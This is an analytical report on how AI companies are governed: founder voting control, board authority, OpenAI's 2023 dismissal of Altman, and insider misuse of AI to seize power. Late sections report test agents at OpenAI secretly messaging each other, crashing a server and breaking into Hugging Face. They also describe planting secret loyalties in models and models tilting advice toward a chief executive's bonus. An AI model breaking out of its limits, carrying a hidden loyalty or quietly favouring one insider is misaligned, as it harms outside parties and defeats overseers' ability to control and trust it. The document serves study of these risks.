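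In May 2026, the law professor Jesse Fried co-wrote a critical analysis of Anthropic's and OpenAI's governance (Fried and Reiter, 2026). In a later interview with Fortune (2026), he criticised the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose members could damage the company's owner, Unilever, and were difficult to remove. If trustees can be as reckless as he thinks that board was, some way to remove them is valuable.

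This is a good argument for an override, but it matters who can use it. Outside investors might end the trust for money, but they do not control the company's models from day to day. Founders and employees do, and a safeguard against insider misuse has to restrain them. An override they control is therefore more worrying than the investors' supermajority that critics first objected to.

Mowshowitz also argues that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this. None of the four serving in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety research, though the original five included Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Experience in central banking, national security or global health may still help trustees judge directors and resist pressure, but they will need independent technical advice to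 question what Anthropic tells them about its models.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which quotes him, also reports that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on this. By contrast, the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation has explicit authority to halt a release.

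Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. But the trustees cannot order the company to withdraw a model. If they learned that an executive was misusing a model, they would have to persuade their directors to intervene or appoint new directors who would, and the model could do a great deal of harm in the meantime.

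## Founder control at Meta, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and newer companies

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can each choose most of the company's directors without the chief executive's agreement. At Meta, SpaceX and Google, only the founders have enough votes to choose the board. SpaceX's board also needs Elon Musk's consent to dismiss him.

### How Zuckerberg kept control of Meta

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, created two classes of shares in 2009, five years after its launch. According to Columbia Business School's *What are the implications of Facebook's multiple class equity structure?*, it converted existing stockholders' stock into Class B shares, which have ten times the votes of the Class A shares meant for later investors. Adweek's *A New IPO-Style Stock Structure for Facebook, But No Official IPO Plans* reported that the company still had no near-term plans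 to go public. The future public stockholders, who had the most reason to object, therefore had no part in the decision.

The change favoured all the early stockholders, not only Mark Zuckerberg. He gained a majority of the votes through contracts in which others, including Facebook's first president, Sean Parker, let him vote their shares. The Benton Institute's *Zuckerberg Takes Control, You Get $100* reported that he owned 28.4% of the Class B shares but controlled the votes of at least 57.1%. Facebook went public in May 2012.

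Zuckerberg's stake has since halved, but his share of the votes has grown. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that he held 60.8% of the votes on 1 April 2026, and its share counts imply that he held about 13.5% of the stock. Class B shares lose their extra votes when their holders sell them, and almost all the other early holders have sold, so he now has 99.8% of that class.

A founder who holds all the ten-vote shares and owns a fraction *s* of the company has a majority of the votes as long as *10s* is greater than *1 − s*, which requires just over one-eleventh of the stock, or 9.1%. Zuckerberg could therefore sell almost a third of his shares and still outvote everyone else combined.

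In 2016, Facebook proposed a class of non-voting shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell more of his stock without losing control. Facebook's *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (2016) argued that this would keep him involved and protect the company's long-term focus. Stockholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017.

A proposal to end Meta's two-class structure received 26.5% of the stockholder vote in May 2026, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's tally. Attendance figures from Meta (2026) show that Zuckerberg held about two-thirds of the votes represented at the meeting. If he cast them all against the proposal, they were enough to defeat it even though at least 78% of the other votes supported it.

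Meta's board also opposed the proposal, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers plan for the long term. Eleven of the twelve directors nominated that year counted as independent. They could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them.

### Musk's control of SpaceX and xAI

Musk's AI company, xAI, registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form that includes a public purpose and is similar to a PBC. It had dropped that status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission. xAI did not announce the change, and journalists found it in state records the following year.

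SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. Under SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation*, the combined company's purpose is to engage in any lawful business. The directors responsible for Musk's AI business therefore no longer have even the loose duty to balance competing interests that a public benefit corporation's board has.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus, estimated that Musk would hold 82.3% of the votes after the June listing if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, which they did. About a fifth of all the votes come from shares that Musk will keep only if SpaceX meets a series of valuation targets and a further goal. For most of these shares, that goal is a Mars colony of at least a million people, and for the rest it is enormous data centres in space. Musk can already vote all of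 these shares, but he would have about 78% of the votes even without them.

At most companies with founder shares, the board can still dismiss the founder as chief executive, as Molla points out in *SpaceX filings reportedly show no one can fire Elon Musk*. SpaceX's charter, however, requires a majority of the Class B stock to approve Musk's removal as chief executive, chairman or director. He holds about 92% of that class, based on the prospectus's figures. Class B holders also elect 51% of the board, rounded up, which would be five seats out of nine. These rules can't be changed without the approval of Class B holders, and they stay in force as long as any Class B shares exist.

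Musk could keep this protection with a much smaller stake than Zuckerberg needs. His Class B shares generally become ordinary shares if he sells them to outsiders, but he needs only to hold more Class B stock than everyone else in that class. The others had about 477 million shares, less than 4% of the company. He could therefore sell more than 90% of his stock and still choose most of the directors and veto his own dismissal. (Anthropic's Class F share has a similar effect: Lichtenberg reported that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say over the controlling vote.)

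Under Bebchuk and Roe's condition, selling stock while keeping the votes would also give Musk more reason to refuse reforms.

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, but his protection against removal is much more recent. SpaceX's *Certificate of Conversion of a Delaware Corporation to a Texas Corporation* (2024) includes the charter the company adopted when it moved to Texas. That charter already provided for ten-vote Class B shares, but its article on directors did not protect Musk's positions. The protection was in place when the company listed two years later.

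Investors objected before SpaceX signed the charter. In May, Fortune (2026) described a letter in which people who oversee investment funds complained that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk could be fired only if he voted against himself. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other asset owners, wrote to Musk and the board about the company's governance on 9 June. SpaceX signed the charter six days later and kept Musk's protection from removal. The listing gave outsiders a chance to object, but they could not make Musk accept a change.

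Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* that even investors who trust Musk's judgement should worry. Musk was 54 when they wrote, and they ask whether he will still be the right leader at 84. If he dies or becomes incapacitated, control of SpaceX would presumably pass to his heirs or to trustees not named in the prospectus. He is also free to spend as much time as he likes on other companies.

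Under the charter, SpaceX also gives up its claim to business opportunities that its directors receive, unless they receive them expressly and solely in their role at the company. For example, if a government approached Musk personally about an AI contract, he could apparently take it to another company he owns.

Bebchuk and Kastiel mainly worry about investors losing money, but weak checks on self-dealing could also make insider misuse harder to stop. Stockholders need 3% of SpaceX's shares to sue its leaders on the company's behalf. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the expected listing price of $135. For a suit over a listed Delaware PBC's public purpose, the required stake is at most $2 million. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, SpaceX stockholders must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes, so they have to approach Musk.

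Musk's admirers see his freedom from such constraints as an advantage. A founder who cannot be fired could also resist investors who want to release a dangerous model. But this protects the public only if the founder is more cautious than the investors, and nobody can step in if the founder misuses the technology.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to secure safeguards by negotiating with a buyer. Google bought the London AI lab in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Facebook had held talks with DeepMind the year before, so the founders had some bargaining power. They asked for a ban on military uses and an ethics board to oversee the technology, and Google reportedly agreed to both.

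It is unclear how binding these promises were. A 2019 press account, citing an anonymous source, described a signed agreement that would give the ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built. The companies did not publish such an agreement, and Google did not name the board's members.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. The options included partly separating DeepMind from Google and giving it a legal structure like those used by nonprofits. The founders reportedly argued that a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google replied that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into the lab.

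In April 2021, Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks about giving DeepMind more independence. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. Two years later, Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Separating DeepMind from Google would now mean dividing the staff and projects that Google has combined.

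Google DeepMind has internal safety reviews, but Alphabet controls the lab, and Alphabet's management can replace the lab's head. Alphabet's board depends on Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. They hold shares with ten votes each under a structure that Google adopted before its 2004 listing, and together they have had slightly more than half the votes in recent years. Neither is chief executive, so they could act as a check on Sundar Pichai, who holds that job. Neither founder has a majority alone, but no independent body can overrule the two together.

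The original condition on military work did not permanently limit Google. In February 2025, the company removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, co-wrote the announcement and may have changed his mind about military work.

A buyer's promise is weak unless someone outside its control can enforce it. Even a signed contract between Google and DeepMind would have been weak after the sale, because Google owned DeepMind. The founders could have asked for a special share, held by outside trustees, with a veto over military use or over changes to the ethics board. Google might have refused or paid less. But the founders had more leverage before the 2014 sale, when they could still refuse to sell, than afterwards, when their main threat was to resign. The acquisition probably mattered more for DeepMind's governance than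 its founding did.

### Newer companies and the spread of founder shares

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Press reports that year said she had one more vote on its board than all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the others one each. Delaware law allows this if the company's charter provides for it. Under the reported terms, Murati could outvote directors who opposed her at the same meeting, while Zuckerberg would have to replace directors who opposed him.

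Extra votes for founders are now common well beyond AI. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, found that 37 of the 90 companies that went public in the United States in 2025, or 41%, had more than one class of shares. The average since 1980 is about 10%. Among technology companies, the proportion has been above 40% every year since 2020 and reached 48% in 2025. Among other companies, it rose more sharply that year, from 17% to 37%. Adams and Ferreira, in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (2026), found a similar trend in a separate database, where the proportion of listings with unequal voting rights rose from about 10% in 2000 to 35% in 2025.

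One likely reason is that founders have gained bargaining power. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*, a study summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown, links the increase to this shift. Investors have also done well from many of these companies. Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat the market by an average of 13.8 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed it by 15.4 points. These returns help explain why investors accept extra votes for founders. They do not show that founder control caused the better performance, because founders of the most promising companies may be best placed to demand those votes.

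Shares with ten votes each are already familiar to investors, so an AI founder can ask for them without proposing something new. A founder's power to veto their own dismissal is much less common, but SpaceX's listing may make it easier for other founders to request it.

### Who can remove each chief executive

The table shows the rules as of December 2026, except for Thinking Machines Lab, where it shows the terms reported in 2025. Most of the rules date from a restructuring, sale or listing, or from preparations for one, rather than from the company's founding.

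| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can replace those people | When the rule was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors | The OpenAI Foundation | 2025 |
| Anthropic | A majority of the board | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | 2023 for the trust's shares, 2026 for the founders' majority |
| Meta | A majority of the board | Zuckerberg | 2009 for the share classes, with voting contracts in place by 2012 |
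| SpaceX, including xAI | Nobody without Musk's consent | Musk | Between 2024 and the 2026 listing |
| Alphabet | A majority of the board | Page and Brin, if they agree | Before the 2004 listing |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board | 2014, when Google bought DeepMind |
| Thinking Machines Lab | The board, where Murati can outvote everyone else | Not publicly known | By 2025 |

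## Board authority on paper and the chief executive's real power

At most of these companies, the directors have the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. This formal authority does not guarantee real authority, which is effective control over what happens. Directors who know little about the business will usually approve what the chief executive proposes, and employees and investors may refuse to go along with directors who know enough to object.

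### How ignorance costs a board control

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior and a subordinate who choose among several possible projects. Here the superior is a board and the subordinate is its chief executive. The projects all look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would be disastrous, so neither side would pick one blindly. The board learns what the projects would do with probability *E*, and the chief executive does so with probability *e*. There are three possible results:

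- The board knows enough to choose, and picks the project it likes best. This has probability *E*.
- Only the chief executive knows enough, and the board approves their recommendation because choosing for itself could turn out much worse. This has probability *(1 − E) × e*.
- Neither knows enough, and nothing happens.

When the board approves a recommendation that it cannot judge, the chief executive has real authority even though the board could legally refuse. Suppose a part-time board has a 10% chance of learning enough to judge the options (*E* = 0.1) and a full-time chief executive has a 90% chance (*e* = 0.9). The chief executive's choice then stands 81% of the time. If the board hires its own staff and auditors and raises *E* to 0.6, the figure falls to 36%.

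Closer oversight may also reduce the chief executive's effort. Aghion and Tirole expect *e* to fall as *E* rises, because people work less on proposals that someone else is likely to replace. If the marginal cost of effort rises in proportion to *e*, a chief executive who chose an *e* of 0.9 under the part-time board would choose 0.4 under the better-staffed one. The last column of the table shows this case.

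| | Part-time board | Board with its own staff | Board with its own staff, less active chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *e* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Board chooses for itself | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Chief executive's choice stands | 81% | 36% | 16% |
| Nothing happens | 9% | 4% | 24% |

Whether the board is better off in the last column depends on how closely its interests match the chief executive's. Let α be the value to the board of the chief executive's favourite project, as a fraction of the value of its own favourite. The board's expected result, before the cost of the extra staff, is *E + (1 − E) × e × α*. If α is 0.5, the better-staffed board gets 0.68 and the part-time board about 0.51. If α is 0.9, the better-staffed board gets only about 0.74 and the part-time board 0.83, so the board does better without the extra staff. The two boards do equally well when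 α is about 0.77.

Close oversight can stifle initiative when people honestly disagree about which project is best. Aghion and Tirole point out that this problem disappears when both sides know in advance which actions are wrong, as with embezzlement, and closer checking then improves behaviour. Secretly using a company's model to swing an election is just as obviously wrong, so the fear of stifling initiative is a poor reason not to audit how insiders use the company's AI.

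Executives may also prefer to withhold information from the board. Let β be the value to the chief executive of the board's favourite project, as a fraction of the value of the chief executive's own favourite. A better-informed board is more likely to impose its favourite, worth β to the chief executive, and less likely to approve the chief executive's recommendation, worth *e* on average. The chief executive therefore gains from informing the board only if β is greater than *e*. When *e* is 0.9, they will keep quiet unless the board's favourite is worth more than 90% as much to them as their own.

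Urgency also weakens boards. If a product will soon be obsolete, each week the board spends investigating it uses up much of its useful life, so the board makes only a cursory check before approving it.

### What happens after an informed board acts

In this model, a board that knows enough always gets its way. Aghion and Tirole assume that the superior's choice never leaves the subordinate worse off than doing nothing would, so they can ignore the possibility that the subordinate quits. They also consider a version in which reversing a project has a fixed cost, and the superior intervenes only if the gain is larger. The cost of dismissing a chief executive depends on what employees, investors and business partners do next, which the directors have to guess in advance.

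If *s* is the probability that a decision survives the reaction to it, the board gets its way with probability *E × s*. With an *E* of 0.6 and an *s* of 0.2, that is 12%. Hiring more auditors to raise *E* to 0.9 would bring it to 18%, while raising *s* to 0.5 with *E* still at 0.6 would bring it to 30%. Information can also raise *s*, since directors with good evidence are more likely to persuade people to accept their decision.

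### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Under the bylaws, a majority of the board could remove any director by signing a written consent, without notice or a meeting, and investors had no vote. Sutskever and the three outside directors had the four votes required.

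The four had been collecting information for some time, and Sutskever testified about this in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that his document on Altman's alleged dishonesty was 52 pages long. He had also discussed removing Altman "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. In video testimony reported by Newsday, Toner said Sutskever's concerns were a starting point and that the directors saw "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause.

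Around noon on Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was dismissing him. Altman had a few minutes' warning, and Microsoft also received little notice. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as its chairman. It expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he quit within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures that day, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

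Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, was leading a planned purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's removal put the sale at risk, so employees who owned stock had a financial reason to want him back. According to press reports on Saturday, the directors agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him but missed a deadline to do so.

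On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. By then Murati was trying to rehire them both. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman, Brockman and several colleagues a new research team. That day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志 that draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, reports that Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

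Even the directors' new chief executive did not fully support them. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. On Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back, and he was chief executive again by Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. The share sale went ahead.

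The departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation. In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. Stokel-Walker notes that WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. OpenAI did not publish a written report. WilmerHale's wording leaves open whether the dismissal was reasonable, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it doesn't have to.

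### What the 2026 testimony added

The trial produced sworn accounts of why the directors had found Altman hard to supervise. Murati testified that he told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. This was incorrect, and she did not believe he was telling the truth when he said it. If a chief executive can mislead the chief technology officer about a safety review, part-time directors have little chance of finding out unless someone tells them.

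Altman denied trying to deceive the board, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he blamed the dispute on "misunderstandings". The jury decided the case on the legal time limit for filing suit, so it did not settle who was right.

California Insider reported that Altman's terms for returning included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. Altman, whom the board was supposed to supervise, and Nadella, whose company had no vote, therefore both had a say in choosing the new board.

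### Which missing condition decided the outcome

The directors had legal power, since Altman's return depended on their agreement. The Star notes that Sutskever voted for his return. The two-thirds rule that OpenAI has since adopted might not have saved Altman's job, because all three nonemployee directors wanted him out.

The directors also had enough information, at least about the decision in front of them. They had Sutskever's document and had heard from senior staff. In the model, *E* was high on this question, although the directors depended on executives willing to speak up against the chief executive.

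The directors didn't have enough senior people who would run the company without Altman. The first resignations came on Friday, and the directors were reportedly ready to give up on Saturday, before Microsoft made its offer. That offer made the shortage much worse because it gave the whole staff somewhere to go together. Money mattered too. The three outside directors held no equity, which protected their judgement from financial pressure, but the employees they needed did. Sutskever estimated in 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News. The same problem could arise at any company where people with no financial stake choose the board or sit on it, including Anthropic.

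Murati's choice was probably the most important one. The board's announcement described her as already leading research, product and safety. She had concerns about Altman and had talked to Sutskever about removing him. If she had agreed in advance to stay on as chief executive, the staff would have had a familiar leader inside OpenAI, and fewer might have signed the letter. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) relays Toner's remark that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. It also reports Murati's explanation that she thought OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not come back.

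Nobody knows how many of the 745 signatories would have left. Signing did not commit them to leaving, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. But if only a third had followed through, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people. They would have continued much the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no control over it. This weakens the argument that a board with a duty to humanity should have let the company collapse.

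### The power of a superstar chief executive

A few months before the dismissal, Hamdani and Kastiel argued in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) that even fully independent directors may defer to a chief executive whom investors consider irreplaceable. They may doubt their own judgement, or think that losing the chief executive would do more damage than keeping one who has committed misconduct. Making the board more independent does not solve this, because independent directors may sincerely hold these views.

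Netflix is one of their examples. Between 2013 and 2020, its stockholders gave majority support to 25 non-binding proposals for governance changes. The company ignored the results, and stockholders kept re-electing its chief executive, Reed Hastings, who owned less than 2% of the shares. (He has since served as a director of Anthropic.) Netflix agreed to more conventional governance only in early 2022, when its share price was falling sharply.

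Hamdani and Kastiel think this power has limits. A chief executive can lose it when investors lose faith, and it is only as great as the contribution people think the chief executive makes to the company's value. If they think that contribution is 5%, they will tolerate misconduct that costs the company up to 5% of its value, which would have been $4.3 billion at OpenAI's planned share price. But if most of the staff will leave with the chief executive, the contribution is close to the company's whole value, and almost no misconduct is costly enough to justify a dismissal.

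The theory fits the reaction at OpenAI better than it fits the directors, who did not defer to Altman. It also does not cover chief executives such as Zuckerberg, who has a majority of the votes and would keep his power even if investors stopped admiring him.

Investors who compare a chief executive's contribution with the harm from misconduct count only the harm to the company, not the harm to outsiders. A chief executive who misused AI to gain influence over a government might raise the share price, at least for a while. Stockholders would then have no financial reason to object, and directors who answered to them would have little support for dismissing the chief executive.

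The idea has some legal influence. In January 2024, a Delaware court quoted Hamdani and Kastiel when it treated Musk as a controlling stockholder in a dispute over his pay at Tesla (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Courts examine a controller's dealings with the company more closely, but this does not make a chief executive easier to dismiss.

### Whether the directors simply did it badly

The OpenAI episode may show poor execution more than weak boards. Nadella took roughly this view at the trial, calling the dismissal "amateur city" and saying he never got clarity about what Altman had not been candid about, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. A better-prepared board might have secured Murati's commitment, explained its reasons to Microsoft and waited until employees had sold their shares. It might also have published some evidence, giving undecided employees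 a reason to hesitate.

Boards have removed celebrated founders before. John Schnatter founded the pizza chain Papa John's, starred in its advertisements and owned almost 30% of its shares. Hamdani and Kastiel describe how he lost his job as chief executive after public remarks that hurt sales, then resigned as chairman in 2018 over further misconduct. The share price rose 11% the day he resigned as chairman. The board then blocked him from buying enough stock to regain control and removed his picture from the company's marketing.

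Unlike Papa John's, however, OpenAI depended on a few hundred specialists who could move to a richer company within a week. Careful preparation was also riskier than the criticism suggests. If Altman had heard of the plan and won over one of the four directors behind it, the board would have split three to three and he would have stayed. Every extra person the directors consulted made a leak more likely, and some of their evidence came from employees who had reason to fear retaliation.

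The criticism is still partly right, because the directors could have approached Murati, who already knew about the concerns, without telling many more people. But a board that can act only if it prepares perfectly and in secret has much less real authority than its bylaws suggest. Besides setting out in the charter who may dismiss the chief executive, founders could improve the board's chances in advance by giving it its own budget and lawyers, keeping a successor ready, and negotiating limits on a major partner's freedom to hire the staff in a crisis.

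### The safety committee since then

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that the committee's two formal requests for a delay met no pushback. At other times, its requests for more data had delayed a model without a formal demand.

A delay is much easier to sustain than a dismissal because employees keep their jobs and their leader, so *s* is probably high. But the delays may also have met no pushback because they did OpenAI little harm. The company has not disclosed when they happened, how long they lasted or what the committee was worried about.

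How often the committee intervenes is a poor measure of its power. Aghion and Tirole caution that people do not propose things they expect a superior to reject, so a powerful superior may rarely need to overrule anyone. Two formal delays could therefore mean either that the committee is weak or that OpenAI's staff take it seriously.

There is more reason to doubt how much the committee knows. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's account of the weeks before shows several points at which someone could have intervened:

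- In May, OpenAI staff noticed agents on separate tasks exchanging messages.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the break-in, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. If nobody had, the committee's *E* for those decisions was zero. Its right to halt a release would not have helped much either, because the agents did the damage during testing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens when neither side knows enough to choose a project, but at OpenAI the agents carried on.

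The committee's resources look closer to those of the part-time board in the table than to the better-staffed one's. The committee appears to have no dedicated staff, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that its members serve only part-time. Not For Private Gain also quoted Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testifying that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's safety rules require an internal group to assess each model, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene, but it needs to know when this process has gone wrong.

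OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the break-in. Paul Christiano, who was appointed to the foundation's board after the incident, should help because he can question technical claims that other directors might have to accept. But at the PBC board meetings he observes, he will mostly learn what executives choose to report. To find out about something like the agents' messages in May, he would need staff with direct access to OpenAI's systems, or employees willing to come to him.

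Christiano's expertise does less to protect a decision after the committee makes it. Halting a major release shortly before a stock market listing could cost employees and investors billions of dollars. Employees could threaten to leave, or investors to withhold money, as they did in 2023. OpenAI has not disclosed any committee decision that imposed a cost on that scale.

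## Which kinds of insider misuse company governance can stop

A board can stop only the misuse it learns about in time, and some kinds are much easier to detect than others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyses the worst cases, in which a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. It counts the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to try.

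A coup is the extreme end of insider misuse. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could undermine civilian control of armed forces, describes a gradual consolidation of power as probably more plausible than a coup. Davidson and colleagues also think that would-be usurpers would most plausibly start with much smaller aims than taking over a country. The same methods would help someone who only wanted to sway a regulator or an election, so the analysis matters even if a coup seems far-fetched.

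### Three routes to illegitimate power

Seizing power has always required help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse orders or leak plans. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could let a leader do without that help.

**AI loyal to one leader.** An organisation could replace its staff with AI systems that obey one person. Davidson and colleagues worry most about this in armies and governments, but they note that a chief executive may find it easy to demand such loyalty inside a private company. Replacing staff this way leaves nobody to object when the boss wants something illegal or something the board has forbidden, even though AI that does what the boss wants sounds like ordinary good management.

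**Secret loyalties.** Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. A chief executive whose AI systems already build new models could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, eventually including systems that a government buys. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports a much milder real case, in which a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

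A few leaders could keep **exclusive access** to the strongest models. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably restrict access to the most dangerous abilities even among their own staff. Those restrictions may not bind a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it saves time or reduces legal risk. The leaders could then use tools their opponents lack to plan political campaigns, persuade people or break into computer systems.

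Each route makes the others easier. Openly obedient AI can plant a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access leaves outside auditors with weaker tools for finding it. A secretly loyal model could also reserve its best work for its hidden beneficiary, which would in effect give that beneficiary exclusive access even if everyone else appears to have the same model.

The analysis concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. The two loyalty routes also depend on governments and armies adopting AI widely. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) describes AI models already in use on classified American military networks, though this is far from AI replacing soldiers.

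### How likely a coup is

*AI-Enabled Coups* calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no probability. Later in 2025, in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up".

He thought it quite likely that a handful of companies would build superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want somewhat more power. He was less sure that a leader would do something as extreme as planting a hidden loyalty, or that the plan would work. He suggested giving two such steps a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16% before allowing for anything else that could go wrong. He then wondered whether his total of 10% should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. Since that total covers both, company governance could prevent only part of the risk.

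Several objections apply mainly to hidden loyalties. Davidson himself pointed out that a better test, invented five years later, might expose the loyalty in a stored copy of the model. He also expects armies to use hundreds of specialised AI systems, with contractors checking the designs, so a loyalty planted in a general-purpose model might never reach the weapons. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, added that a leader who can give a model secret goals should worry that it already has some of its own. Davidson replied that the company might have good tests for this, but agreed that the fear could make some leaders hesitate.

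*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than AI that develops bad goals by itself. Few people could plausibly benefit from a hidden loyalty, so investigators know whom to suspect. Models from rival companies are unlikely to share a loyalty and can check one another. An attacker would also probably have to instruct an AI system to do the work, and logs could contain those instructions.

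Others may doubt that insiders would want to seize power. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* openly assumes a power-hungry chief executive and leaves readers to judge how dubious that assumption is. Davidson and colleagues do not say how common such people are, but on the podcast Davidson accused Elon Musk of a smaller abuse, altering the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to promote political views he likes.

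These objections are much weaker against exclusive access, which requires no secret training or sale to an army. A leader could drift into it without planning to seize anything. Exclusive access is probably the most pressing of the three routes for company governance.

### What an overseer would need to know, and how soon

To catch AI that is loyal to one leader, an overseer needs to know whose instructions the company's AI systems follow when people disagree. Directors can ask to see the instructions the systems have been given and have someone test the systems, for example by telling one to hide spending from the board. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI in private companies should refuse to help executives undermine the board's oversight. The board probably has months to act, because replacing a workforce with AI takes time, but it has to act while enough people remain to run the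 company without the chief executive.

AI may also favor the boss without being asked to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much of an investment a fictional company should cut. They told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The models could see that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million.

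When income was just short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting about 8 percentage points more of the budget than when the bonus was already safe. For models reporting to the auditor, the increase was about 4 points. The difference between the two groups is modest and statistically borderline. Three of the eight models did not significantly favour the chief executive's bonus, and none was among the strongest models of late 2026. Still, directors who take advice from the company's AI have reason to ask whom its instructions tell it to report to.

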